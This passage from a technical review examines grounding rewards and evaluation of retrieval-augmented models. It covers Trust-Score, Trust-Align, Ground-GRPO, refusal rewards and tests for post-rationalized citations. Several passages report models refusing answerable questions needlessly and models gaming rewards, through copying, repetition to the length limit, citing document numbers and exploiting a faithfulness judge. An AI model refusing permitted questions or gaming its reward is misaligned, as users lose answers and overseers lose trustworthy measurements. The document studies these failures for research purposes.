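The first step is to separate the effect of copying from the effect of better writing. Suppose a base model copies 30% of its sentences, with the RAGTruth error rates given earlier, so 9.1% of its sentences are unsupported. After training it copies 60%, and the error rate of its written sentences has fallen from 12.2% to 10.2%. The overall rate is now 5.2%. If the model had kept copying only 30%, its rate would have been

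$$0.7 \times 10.2\% + 0.3 \times 1.9\% = 7.7\%$$

Better writing therefore accounts for 1.4 points of the 3.9-point fall, and extra copying for the other 2.5. The 1.4 points may be an overestimate if the model now copies the sentences it used to get wrong, so counts have to be reported alongside the rates.

Besides the answer rate and the other outcomes fixed before training, the experimenter should report the following for both the base model and the trained one:

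- the share of words and the share of sentences copied, with the rule used to detect copying
- the unsupported share of written sentences alone, according to a held-out checker and a human sample
- the number of supported written sentences per answer, leaving out empty ones
- the share of written sentences that are empty
- the number of words per answer, and the share of answers with no written sentence
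- a measure of whether the answer addresses the question, such as the share of reference facts it includes

The count of supported, non-empty written sentences is the hardest of these measures to improve by a shortcut, because copying, shortening and writing empty sentences all lower it. Padding with supported but irrelevant facts still raises it, so it should be used with the last measure.

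## Accounting for refusals and unanswerable questions

A refusal makes no claims, so any training that makes a model refuse more often lowers the number of unsupported claims, even if the model gets no better at using its passages. The penalty on copying described in the previous section had this effect.

Refusals can lower the rate of unsupported claims as well as their total number. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with five claims each. The passages contain the answers to 60 of the questions, and 5% of the model's claims on those are unsupported. On the 40 unanswerable questions, half of its claims are unsupported. Altogether, 115 of the 500 claims, or 23%, lack support. If the model learns to refuse exactly the 40 unanswerable questions, the rate falls to 5%, although its other 60 answers are unchanged. If it refuses 40 questions at random instead, the rate stays at about 23%. The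 total still falls by 40%, but readers lose about 24 answers that the passages could have supported.

A test needs both answerable and unanswerable questions to distinguish these two models. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score if all the questions were unanswerable, and a test with only answerable questions can't show whether a model refuses when the evidence is insufficient.

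### Justified and needless refusals

Given only passage 1, a model can meet either kind of question about goats:

| | "Which animal do goats descend from?" (in passage 1) | "When did herders first tame goats?" (not in passage 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Model answers** | Answer with evidence available | Answer without evidence |
| **Model refuses** | Needless refusal | Justified refusal |

An answer given without evidence fails a test of grounding even when it is correct, as "about 10,000 years ago" is here. When evidence is available, the answer still needs the same claim-by-claim scoring as before, because it can contain unsupported claims.

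A model can refuse needlessly even after finding the evidence. Sim and colleagues describe a model asked to find the highest goalscorer in world football. In its written reasoning, it settled on Josef Bican, with 805 goals and two sources, but in its final answer it said it couldn't find the information.

Labelling questions as answerable or unanswerable also takes care. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, call a question answerable if the retrieved passages entail at least one claim from the reference answer. They check this with an entailment model because matching words isn't enough. For example, the reference answer to a question about the number of state parks in Virginia is 38, and one retrieved passage mentions "38 miles" of the Appalachian Trail. Without the entailment check, the number of questions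 labelled answerable in their QAMPARI test set rose from 295 to 586 out of 1,000.

Under their definition, a question also counts as answerable even if the passages cover only a small part of it, and as unanswerable if the passages support a good answer that differs from the reference. Someone should therefore read a sample of the "unanswerable" questions before treating every answer to them as a failure.

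### How Trust-Score works

Song and colleagues combine refusals, correctness and citations in a measure called Trust-Score. Suppose a test set has $A$ answerable and $U$ unanswerable questions, and the model answers $x$ of the answerable ones and $y$ of the unanswerable ones. The refusal component averages two F1 scores (an F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall), one for the decision to answer and one for the decision to refuse:

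$$F_{\text{ans}} = \frac{2x}{(x+y)+A} \qquad F_{\text{ref}} = \frac{2(U-y)}{(A-x)+(U-y)+U} \qquad F_{GR} = \frac{F_{\text{ans}}+F_{\text{ref}}}{2}$$

The correctness component ignores reference claims that the passages lack, so a model gains nothing by remembering them. For each answerable question that the model answers, it takes the share of the remaining reference claims that appear in the answer. If these shares add up to $S$, then

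$$F_{AC} = \frac{2S}{(x+y)+A}$$

The citation component, $F_{GC}$, is the harmonic mean of ALCE's citation recall and precision, averaged over answered questions only. Trust-Score is the plain average of the three:

$$\text{Trust-Score} = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(F_{GR} + F_{AC} + F_{GC})$$

A model that always answers has $x = A$ and $y = U$. Its $F_{\text{ref}}$ is 0, so its refusal score is $A/(2A+U)$, which is 610/1,558 or 39.15% on ASQA. Similarly, a model that always refuses scores $U/(2U+A)$.

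| | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions | 610 | 295 | 207 |
| Unanswerable questions | 338 | 705 | 793 |
| Refusal score if the model always answers | 39.15 | 22.78 | 17.15 |
| Refusal score if it always refuses | 26.28 | 41.35 | 44.23 |
| Refusal score if it refuses half at random | 48.9 | 47.8 | 45.3 |

Refusing at random, with a coin toss for each question, is a fairer baseline than always answering or always refusing, because it gets a higher refusal score than either on all three datasets. A model that used to answer every ELI5 question could raise its score from 17 to 45 this way without learning to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

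A model that refuses every question scores zero on the other two components, so its overall score on ASQA is only 8.8. But a model can score much higher by answering just a few questions. LLaMA-3-8B, prompted with two examples, answered only 14 of the 948 ASQA questions and scored 39.4 overall. It cited well in those 14 answers, so its citation score was 86.5, which contributed 28.8 of the 39.4 points.

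### Trust-Align

Song and colleagues also trained models to score well on this measure, using Trust-Align. They paired questions from the ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5 training sets with different mixtures of relevant and irrelevant passages. For answerable questions, GPT-4 wrote the preferred response from the reference claims, with citations. For unanswerable ones, the preferred response was a standard refusal. The rejected responses were flawed outputs from a fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, with errors including needless refusals, answers without evidence and bad citations. They then ran DPO on the 19,000 pairs with the worst errors.

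The trained models beat the competing methods in 26 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. Trained this way, LLaMA-3-8B scored 69.2 on ASQA, 55.0 on QAMPARI and 44.9 on ELI5. With the same model, FRONT, an earlier method for training models to cite, scored 56.7, 18.9 and 27.2. FRONT almost never refuses, and the refusal component accounts for 15.2 points of the 17.7-point gap on ELI5.

A better-controlled comparison removed the unanswerable questions from Trust-Align's training data. LLaMA-3-8B trained on the remaining data answered every ASQA question and scored 59.0 overall. Including the refusal examples raised that score by about ten points, mostly through its refusal component. The citation score also rose, from 81.4 to 88.3, but the model trained with refusals left 413 questions unanswered. If those were the hardest questions to cite sources for, skipping them would have raised the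 average citation score even if the model cited no better.

The answer rate gives $x + y$, so anyone can work out $x$ and $y$ from the published refusal score. For the trained LLaMA-3-8B, the results are:

| | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with evidence available | 416 | 147 | 73 |
| Needless refusals | 194 | 148 | 134 |
| Answers without evidence | 119 | 77 | 82 |
| Justified refusals | 219 | 628 | 711 |

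The model can distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions to some degree. On ELI5 it answered 35% of the answerable questions and 10% of the unanswerable ones. But it refused about a third of the answerable questions on ASQA, half on QAMPARI and two-thirds on ELI5. These refusal rates can't be read from the Trust-Scores alone.

On ExpertQA, which was not used in training, this model scored 54.9 and a prompted GPT-4 scored 54.7. By the same calculation, though, the trained model answered about 38% of the answerable questions and 7% of the unanswerable ones, while GPT-4 answered about 90% and 64%. The better choice depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be, which differs between a hospital and a trivia app.

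### Ground-GRPO

Sim and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of fixed pairs. Their method, Ground-GRPO, uses the answer and citation rewards described in the first section, worth up to one point per statement. The model also receives up to two points for laying out its response correctly, and a badly laid-out response receives no answer or citation rewards.

The model first practises answering and citing on 300 answerable questions. A second training stage uses 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable, and adds the refusal reward. A response counts as a refusal if it is worded at least roughly 85% like a standard refusal sentence. Sim and colleagues split the training because learning to judge answerability, find answers and cite them all at once gives a noisy signal. The two stages together beat the second stage alone in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset.

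Under that refusal reward, a justified refusal earns about one point and a failed attempt at an answerable question earns 0.5. An attempt with one correct, well-cited statement earns 1.5. Refusing an answerable question or answering an unanswerable one earns nothing. Let $p$ be the probability that the passages contain the answer. A model that always finds the answer when it is there scores more on average by responding than by refusing when $1.5p > 1 - p$, or $p > 40\%$. The reward also encourages some guessing, because even a model that would fail every attempt scores more by responding when $0.5p > 1 - p$, or $p > 67\%$.

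Sim and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, each in an instruction-tuned version and a reasoning version that writes out its thinking first. Averaged over ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5, Trust-Score rose by 11.5 points for the reasoning models and 7.0 for the instruction-tuned ones. The instruction-tuned results on ASQA varied widely:

- Qwen3-8B improved the most clearly. Its refusal score rose from 42.0 to 66.7 and its citation score from 74.7 to 88.0.
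- Qwen3-4B got worse overall, falling from 58.19 to 55.53. Its correctness fell by 11 points and its refusal score by two, while its citation score rose by about five. After training it answered 944 of the 948 questions.
- LLaMA-3.1-8B went from answering between 1% and 4% of questions to answering all of them, on ASQA and on the other two datasets.

After training, LLaMA's refusal scores were exactly those of a model that always answers. On ELI5, its refusal score fell from about 44 to 17. But a model that starts answering also gains correctness and citation points, and in a three-part average these gains can outweigh the loss of every justified refusal. Qwen3-4B had the reverse problem, in that its correctness fell by 11 points but its average fell by less than three.

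Even the refusal score on its own can hide a large difference. Sim and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on Trust-Align's preferred responses, and on ELI5 the two versions came out level:

| Qwen3-8B on ELI5 | Fine-tuned on examples | Ground-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal score | 64.3 | 64.2 |
| Answerable questions answered | 76 of 207 | 132 of 207 |
| Unanswerable questions answered | 82 of 793 | 210 of 793 |

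All three reasoning models improved by 6 to 19 points on ExpertQA, a test of unfamiliar questions. Among the instruction-tuned models, Qwen3-8B rose from 39.1 to 60.9, while Qwen3-4B fell by three points and LLaMA-3.1-8B by nine.

Another experiment suggests that the refusal reward alone didn't teach the models to refuse. When Sim and colleagues removed the half-point penalty for bad citations, both Qwen3 models began answering nearly every question. On QAMPARI, the 8B model's refusal score fell from 67.96 to 22.78, which is again the score for never refusing. When a reward has several parts, checking the answer rate each time a part changes would catch shifts like this.

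### Refusal rewards for search agents

Deciding whether to refuse is harder for a model that runs its own searches, because more searching might make an unanswerable question answerable. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search Wikipedia to answer questions that need several facts. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for refusing.

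When training started from the untrained model, a fixed refusal reward of just 0.05 led it to refuse 99.9% of questions. GRPO's normalisation is a likely reason. If 15 of 16 sampled responses are wrong and one is a refusal, the refusal's advantage is 3.87 whether its reward is 0.05 or 1. Refusing is also much easier to learn than a long search. Fixed refusal rewards did not cause this collapse when the model had first learned from 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model.

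Zhang and colleagues' own method, abstention-aware reinforcement learning (AWA-RL), sets the refusal reward separately for each question. It measures the share $p$ of attempts that the model gets right without a refusal reward, then sets the reward for refusing to $1 - p^{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is called the "courage" factor. If the model solves a question 30% of the time, the reward for refusing is 0.70 with $\gamma = 1$, so refusing is the better choice. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the reward is only 0.21, and trying is better. The method also lowers the refusal reward when the model refuses more often than these success rates predict, and raises it when the model refuses less often.

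These are averages over three datasets for models that had learned from the example searches:

| Refusal reward | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |

AWA-RL reduced wrong answers by 15.7 points but also reduced correct answers by 2.3 points. Compared with the fixed reward of 0.2, it produced about as many wrong answers and four points more correct ones, which is the best evidence that adapting the reward to the question helps. The study covers one small model, and it counts wrong answers instead of unsupported claims.

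Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, adapt the reward using only the responses sampled during training. They had found that when LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct answered a Natural Questions item with "I don't know", its other attempts were sometimes nearly all correct. Their method therefore raises the reward for refusing when the other attempts in the group fail. With their default settings, the reward for a refusal is about 0.44 if one of six attempts is right and about −0.44 if five of six are.

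### When refusing is better than guessing

All of these rewards imply a view of how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. To make it explicit, give +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. If a model has probability $p$ of being correct, answering has an expected score of $p - \lambda(1-p)$. That is above zero when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The model should answer when it is more than 50% confident if the penalty is $\lambda = 1$, more than 75% if $\lambda = 3$, and more than 90% if $\lambda = 9$. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating one of these thresholds in the prompt, though it prints the middle penalty as 2 and the formula gives 3. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives $1-\tau$ for a correct answer, $-\tau$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. This is the same rule with every score divided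 by $1+\lambda$, so $\tau$ is the confidence threshold.

Which training method scores best can depend on the choice of $\lambda$. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-3.1-8B to answer factual questions from CRAG, a benchmark that supplies retrieved documents. Correct answers earned +1 and wrong answers −1, while the reward for refusing varied between runs. The last three columns show the formula applied to their results, per 100 questions.

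| Refusal reward | Correct | Wrong | Refused | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 48.8 | 5.3 | −81.7 |
| −1 | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | **60.3** | 20.8 | −58.2 |
| −0.5 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 57.7 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 56.6 | **37.2** | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 50.5 | 34.7 | **3.1** |

Wei and colleagues concluded that a refusal reward of 0 works best, because they scored models with $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 3$, the model trained with a refusal reward of +0.5 scores highest and is the only one that beats refusing every question, though barely. This is expected because, with rewards of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, a refusal reward of $r$ makes answering worthwhile above a confidence of $(1+r)/2$. For $r = 0.5$ that is 75%, the same threshold that $\lambda = 3$ sets. At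 $\lambda = 9$, all five models do worse than one that always refuses.

The table also shows that with a refusal reward of 0, wrong answers fell by 24.1 percentage points, from 43.5% to 19.4%. Correct answers rose by about a third of that amount, and refusals rose by the rest.

A prompt can make a model refuse more often without making it follow the stated threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave the scoring rule to 12 versions of small open models that answered from memory. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average refusal rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. But with that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the refusal rate by less than one percentage point.

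### Reporting a curve

Reporting a single score means choosing $\lambda$ for the reader, so the experimenter should plot each model's score against $\lambda$, over a range chosen before training. A model that always refuses appears as a horizontal line at zero. If each model's refusal behaviour is fixed, its score is a straight line, and two lines cross at the penalty where the better choice changes.

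If the model's confidence scores are available, the experimenter can also make the model refuse when its confidence is below the threshold that each $\lambda$ implies. This tests whether the model can rank its answers by reliability, separately from whether training left it too cautious. The scores need to be calibrated on similar questions. When Moon calibrated them on one trivia dataset and applied a 75% threshold to another, the threshold did worse than giving the model the option to abstain.

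For long answers, the same rule can score claims: +1 for each supported claim and $-\lambda$ for each unsupported one, with refusals contributing nothing. The model should then include the date of goat domestication only if the chance that the passages support it exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. In the worked example from the section on outcomes, the base model made 5.4 supported and 0.6 unsupported claims per question, and the trained model made 2.0 and 0.1. Their scores are equal when

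$$5.4 - 0.6\lambda = 2.0 - 0.1\lambda$$

which gives $\lambda = 6.8$. The trained model is the better choice only if one unsupported claim does more harm than 6.8 supported claims do good. That may well be true of drug doses, but probably not of goats.

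## Testing whether the answer came from the cited passage

A model asked about goats may write "Domestic goats descend from the bezoar ibex" and cite passage 1, which supports the claim. But the model may have answered from what it learned in training and then looked for a passage to cite. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. It defines a citation as faithful only if the passage supports the statement and also helped cause the model to write it.

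In their example, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites two documents. Document 1 names Berlin as the capital, while document 2 only praises its nightlife. If the model answered from memory, both citations are post-rationalized, although the first is correct. The model could have written the same text after reading document 1, so a reader can't tell from the answer alone whether it came from memory or from the document.

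Whether a model uses the cited passage or its memory matters when the passages change or conflict with what it remembers. Suppose a hospital lowers a recommended dose from 10 mg to 5 mg. A model that reads the new guideline will give the new dose, but one that relies on memory may keep giving the old dose while citing the new guideline. Before the change, both models could have had the same unsupported-claim rate in testing, and a reward based only on support would have been the same for both.

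Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found a mechanism that could produce post-rationalization. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on short questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other to see which ones changed the model's tendency to start a citation. That tendency depended heavily on whether the subject of the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer mattered less than they had expected. They conclude that the process that triggers a citation can run alongside the one that produces the answer. The evidence comes from one small model and mostly from questions with a single document.

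### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built for retrieval-augmented answering. They took a short cited phrase from the model's answer, added it to another document and asked the question again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document for it 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had previously cited it for something else. They did not measure how often the model would have cited these documents without the added phrase.

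Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added that control:

1. The model answers from five passages and ends each sentence with exactly one citation.
2. A program picks the four consecutive words in a sentence that have the most characters. It adds them to the end of a retrieved passage that the answer did not cite.
3. The model answers again with the same prompt and no randomness in its word choices.
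4. The program finds the new sentence that best matches the original and checks whether it cites the altered passage.
5. The experimenter runs the same test without the added words and subtracts the resulting rate.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about Ledger. The program then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

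The rate caused by planting is

$$\text{Attr} = P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{control})$$

In the main version of the test, the control rate is zero by design because removing the four words restores the original passages, so the model repeats its original answer, which did not cite the chosen passage. On Natural Questions, the base model's citation moved to the altered passage for 52 of 371 sentences, or 14.0%. The rates were 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID (another set of questions answered from Wikipedia) and 2.9% on RAGTruth. A rate from one dataset therefore doesn't describe the model in general.

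### How the control exposed a false result

Another version planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. Khan and Bhuyan first counted any citation of that passage in the new answer and found raw rates of 79% to 90%. With nothing planted, the rate was 100%, because the program had chosen passages that the answer already cited. Subtracting this control rate gives −10 to −21 percentage points, so the high raw rates came from the choice of passages and are not evidence of widespread post-rationalization.

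A stricter count included only the sentence whose words the program had planted. After subtracting the control, the rates were 10.6% to 19.7%, so there was some post-rationalization here too. Wallat and colleagues also looked for citations attached to the planted phrase, so this error doesn't necessarily explain their 55% figure.

A third version replaced an uncited passage with one from an unrelated question before planting the words. This version needed a control run to measure how often the models cited the unrelated passage without the planted words. They did so in only 17 of 7,625 cases, so the control made little difference to this result.

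### Three trained search agents

Khan and Bhuyan also tested Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents trained from the same base model. They calculated a difference-in-differences for each agent by subtracting each model's control from its rate, then subtracting the base model's result from the agent's. The table shows each rate from the main version, with the difference from the base model in percentage points.

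| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% (−1.2) | 14.1% (+0.1) | 14.7% (+0.7) |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% (+4.3) | 7.5% (−1.6) | 12.2% (+3.1) |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% (−0.9) | 13.6% (−1.2) | 18.6% (+3.8) |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% (+1.3) | 3.6% (+0.8) | 5.9% (+3.0) |

Only R-Search's increase on RAGTruth was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 4.8 points from resampling whole questions. The increase was not significant in the version with unrelated passages or under the looser count, so the evidence that R-Search got worse is weak.

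The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more. That is half the base model's rate on Natural Questions, so an agent could have made a useful improvement there without the test detecting it. The RAGTruth results are more precise, and none of the agents' intervals includes an improvement of more than 0.7 points.

These results don't show whether grounding rewards reduce post-rationalization, because no agent was rewarded for citing the passage a sentence came from. The agents were rewarded for correct final answers, and R-Search was also rewarded for steps in its search. The experiment shows only that these agents did not become detectably better at citing as a side effect of this training. It also can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of extra practice on retrieval questions, because it didn't include a model trained on the same data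 without reinforcement learning.

The agents could not run their own searches in this experiment, so training might still affect citations when they choose the queries. The unfamiliar format may also have affected their behaviour. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model. If it skipped the questions whose answers were hardest to support with citations, its measured post-rationalization rate would be too low.

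A moved citation is also hard to interpret. The passage now contains the planted words, so a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages. The model may also have found the answer in the Ledger article, then chosen its citation by matching words. The test therefore shows that wording can determine which passage the model cites, but not that the answer came from memory. The program always added the words at the end of a passage, so their position may also affect the citation.

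### Changing the fact

A more direct way to find where an answer came from is to change the fact in the passages, as the benchmarks with altered passages do. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) applied this idea to cited answers in *Cited but Unused*. They chose a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original number, they counted the claim as coming from memory.

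On ASQA, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that could be classified came from the model's memory rather than the altered passages, depending on the model. The rate was 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the base model in Khan and Bhuyan's experiment. In one case, the altered passages dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, but the model wrote that it began in 1037 and cited two of those passages. The four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters gave citations for 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about the same share as for claims from the passages.

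Two details strongly affected these rates. Abbas and colleagues first changed the dates in the passages but not in their titles, so a model could still get the original date from a title. Correcting this, and excluding cases where the question contained the date, lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. The rate was also lower when they moved dates by two to five years (4.6%) than when they moved them by 120 to 200 years (16.3%). A model may be right to reject an absurd date, so small changes better test whether it uses its sources.

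They also found that four small entailment models could not tell claims from memory apart from claims taken from the passages. They argue that support checks cannot detect when a model answers from memory, because the model picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That argument holds when the passage and the model's memory agree, but in this experiment the passages contradicted the claims from memory, so a good support checker should have caught many of them. The result is better evidence that these particular checkers miss changed numbers than it is for the broader argument.

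### Removing a passage

CTRL-RAG, the training method from Tan and colleagues, removes a document and measures how much less likely the model's answer becomes. Let $q$ be the question, $D$ the documents and $D^+$ those that annotators have marked as supporting the reference answer. For an answer $y$, the method calculates

$$E(y) = \log P(y \mid q, D) - \min_{d \in D^+} \log P(y \mid q, D \setminus \{d\})$$

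The second term uses whichever supporting document causes the largest drop when removed. If $E(y)$ is above 1, the reward is

$$R(y) = \frac{E(y)}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Otherwise, the reward is zero.

Suppose a 16-token answer about the bezoar ibex has a probability of 0.5 with passage 1 and 0.005 without it. Then $E(y) = \ln 100 \approx 4.6$, and the reward is about 1.15. If the model could already produce the answer with a probability of 0.4 without the passage, $E(y)$ would be only 0.22 and the reward would be zero.

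Dividing by $\sqrt{T}$ limits the advantage of long answers. Without a correction for length, the model learned to repeat itself until it reached the length limit. Tan and colleagues also dropped the KL penalty, because training collapsed within 20 steps at all four penalty strengths they tried.

Their best evidence that the models rely more on the documents comes from PRGB, the benchmark with altered facts that they built. The table shows accuracy after supervised training alone and after adding reinforcement learning with each reward. The combined reward is the removal reward multiplied by correctness.

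| Model | Supervised only | Correctness reward | Removal reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 84.7 | 86.7 | 88.1 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 74.1 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reasoning | 84.5 | 85.9 | 89.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, without reasoning | 73.8 | 76.7 | 78.7 | 79.3 |

In Tan and colleagues' detailed results, the removal reward's gain over the correctness reward on PRGB ranges from zero to 3.6 points. This doesn't support their claim, given in the section on test questions, that the gain is more than three points in every comparison. The comparisons are still useful evidence, because training with each reward started from the same supervised model and PRGB doesn't use the likelihood measure from training.

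They also report how much the documents improve accuracy on ordinary questions. One trained model scored 0.838 with documents and 0.279 without them, a difference of 0.559, compared with 0.429 for an existing Qwen3 model. But the trained model's difference grew by only 6% during reinforcement learning. Much of its advantage over the Qwen3 model must therefore have come from something other than reinforcement learning.

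A large drop in likelihood doesn't prove that the model took its facts from the document. The measure covers every token in the answer, including citation markers and phrases copied from the document. Tan and colleagues found that document numbers such as "2" and "3" consistently received high rewards. A model could therefore get a higher reward by mentioning document numbers or copying distinctive wording, even if it could have stated the fact without the document.

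A small drop in the answer's probability after removing a passage doesn't prove that the answer came from memory either. If two passages name the bezoar ibex, removing one may hardly change the probability, even if the model used that passage. The model may also follow a passage when it could have answered without it. Abbas and colleagues identified 220 claims for which Qwen2.5-7B could give the original number without any passages. When they changed the number in the passages, the model followed the change for 191 of those claims.

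Another test measured how well the drop in likelihood after removing one passage at a time shows whether a claim came from the passages or from the model's memory. The AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, was between 0.54 and 0.67 for the six models, so the drop is a poor guide to the source of any single claim.

### Checking whether reasoning follows the search results

When a search agent writes out its reasoning, a judge can check whether that reasoning uses what the search returned. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced VERITAS, which checks whether each search follows from the reasoning before it, whether the next reasoning step uses the retrieved text, and whether the final answer follows from the last reasoning step.

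Search-R1's main weakness was the second link, between the retrieved text and the agent's reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that the reasoning used the retrieved text 56.4% of the time on HotpotQA. In one example, the agent had to find the title of Louisa Goldman's husband. The retrieved text named Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman as a banker's parents, but the agent wrote that there was no information about her husband.

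The score depends on what the agent writes down, so it can miss evidence that the agent used without mentioning it. Another version of Search-R1 often went straight to its next search without discussing the results. It scored 0.241 on Natural Questions, against 0.685 for the standard version, yet its answers matched the reference answers slightly more often (48.8% against 48.0%).

Xu and colleagues then trained an agent with Search-R1's reward for correct answers plus a reward for using the retrieved text. To supply the second reward, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model to reproduce Claude 3.7 Sonnet's labels on examples of Search-R1's reasoning. Averaged over seven datasets, the score for using the retrieved text rose from 0.608 to 0.697. Exact match with the reference answers rose from 43.1% to 44.7%.

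The researchers introduced the faithfulness reward gradually after the first pass through the training data. When they used it from the start, the faithfulness score reached 0.766 but exact match was only 43.3%. They interpret this as the model learning to exploit the reward.

The increase from 0.608 to 0.697 is weak evidence because the same 14-billion-parameter model supplied the reward and the final scores. Xu and colleagues say they used a separate judge to avoid this problem, but that judge scored only existing agents, not the ones they trained. They also found 91% agreement between the reward model and human labels on 100 examples, but those examples came from Search-R1 before the new training, so they can't show whether the reward model became easier to fool. The judge's instructions were only to check whether the reasoning "considers" the retrieved text, which a model could satisfy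 by mentioning the text and then answering from memory.

### Using a test that the reward did not use

Each test provides evidence about a different part of the process:

| Test | What it can show | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Add the answer's words to an uncited passage | Whether wording changes the citation | Where the answer came from |
| Change a fact in every passage | Whether the answer follows the passages | How the model handles claims without an easily changed fact |
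| Remove a passage | Whether the passage makes the answer more likely | Whether the model needed it for the facts or only the wording |
| Judge the written reasoning | Whether the reasoning discusses the evidence | Whether that reasoning produced the answer |

The best test for a model also depends on how it was trained. A model trained to improve one of these measures may learn to raise the score without relying more on its sources. For example, Tan and colleagues found that, as training went on, the model gave answers a lower probability when their key document was removed, and concluded that it was relying less on memory. But their reward directly encouraged that change, so it isn't independent evidence. Their PRGB results are more convincing.

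Chuang and colleagues also used removal to train a model to cite, but had GPT-4o score the results, which avoids testing the model on its own reward. But GPT-4o judged whether the cited text supported each statement, so the improved scores don't show that the statements came from the cited text.

Khan and Bhuyan suggest turning their planting test into a reward by penalising a model when its citation follows the planted words. A model could learn to ignore words added at the end of a passage without becoming more faithful in other ways. Experimenters who use this reward should therefore test the model by changing facts, or at least by planting words in different places and formats.

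The next experiment should compare a model trained with a grounding reward to one trained only for answer quality, using the same passages. It should use planted words to test how the models choose citations and changed facts to test where their answers come from. Detecting a fall in post-rationalization from 14% to 10% with 80% power would take about 1,030 independent claims from each model, whereas Khan and Bhuyan had 371 from the base model on Natural Questions.

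## Judging published claims of reduced hallucination

Six trials published between 2024 and October 2026 report that a grounding reward improved a model's citations or made unsupported claims rarer. The reported falls range from 3 to 27 percentage points, but the researchers counted different things and used different baselines, so a bigger fall doesn't mean a better reward. The steps in the earlier sections reduce to eight questions that a reader can ask about any such result:

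1. Did the researchers train the same base model in the same way, but without the grounding reward?
2. Did a held-out checker score the answers?
3. Did people label answers from both models?
4. How often did each model refuse?
5. How many claims did each answer contain?
6. How much text did each model copy?
7. Did the test use a dataset that was absent from training?
8. Did the researchers repeat the training with several random seeds?

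Nobody can tell whether the reward caused the change without the matched model in question 1. If questions 4 to 6 are unanswered, a trial can show that unsupported claims became rarer, but not that readers got better answers.

### Six trials

*Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024), the earliest of these papers, trained LLaMA-2 models to cite sources and compared fine-grained rewards with holistic ones. The fine-grained rewards gave larger gains on almost all metrics and datasets. Citation recall and precision rose while correctness stayed level or improved. The tests included ExpertQA, which was not used in training. However, a model can raise both citation scores by attaching better citations to the same claims.

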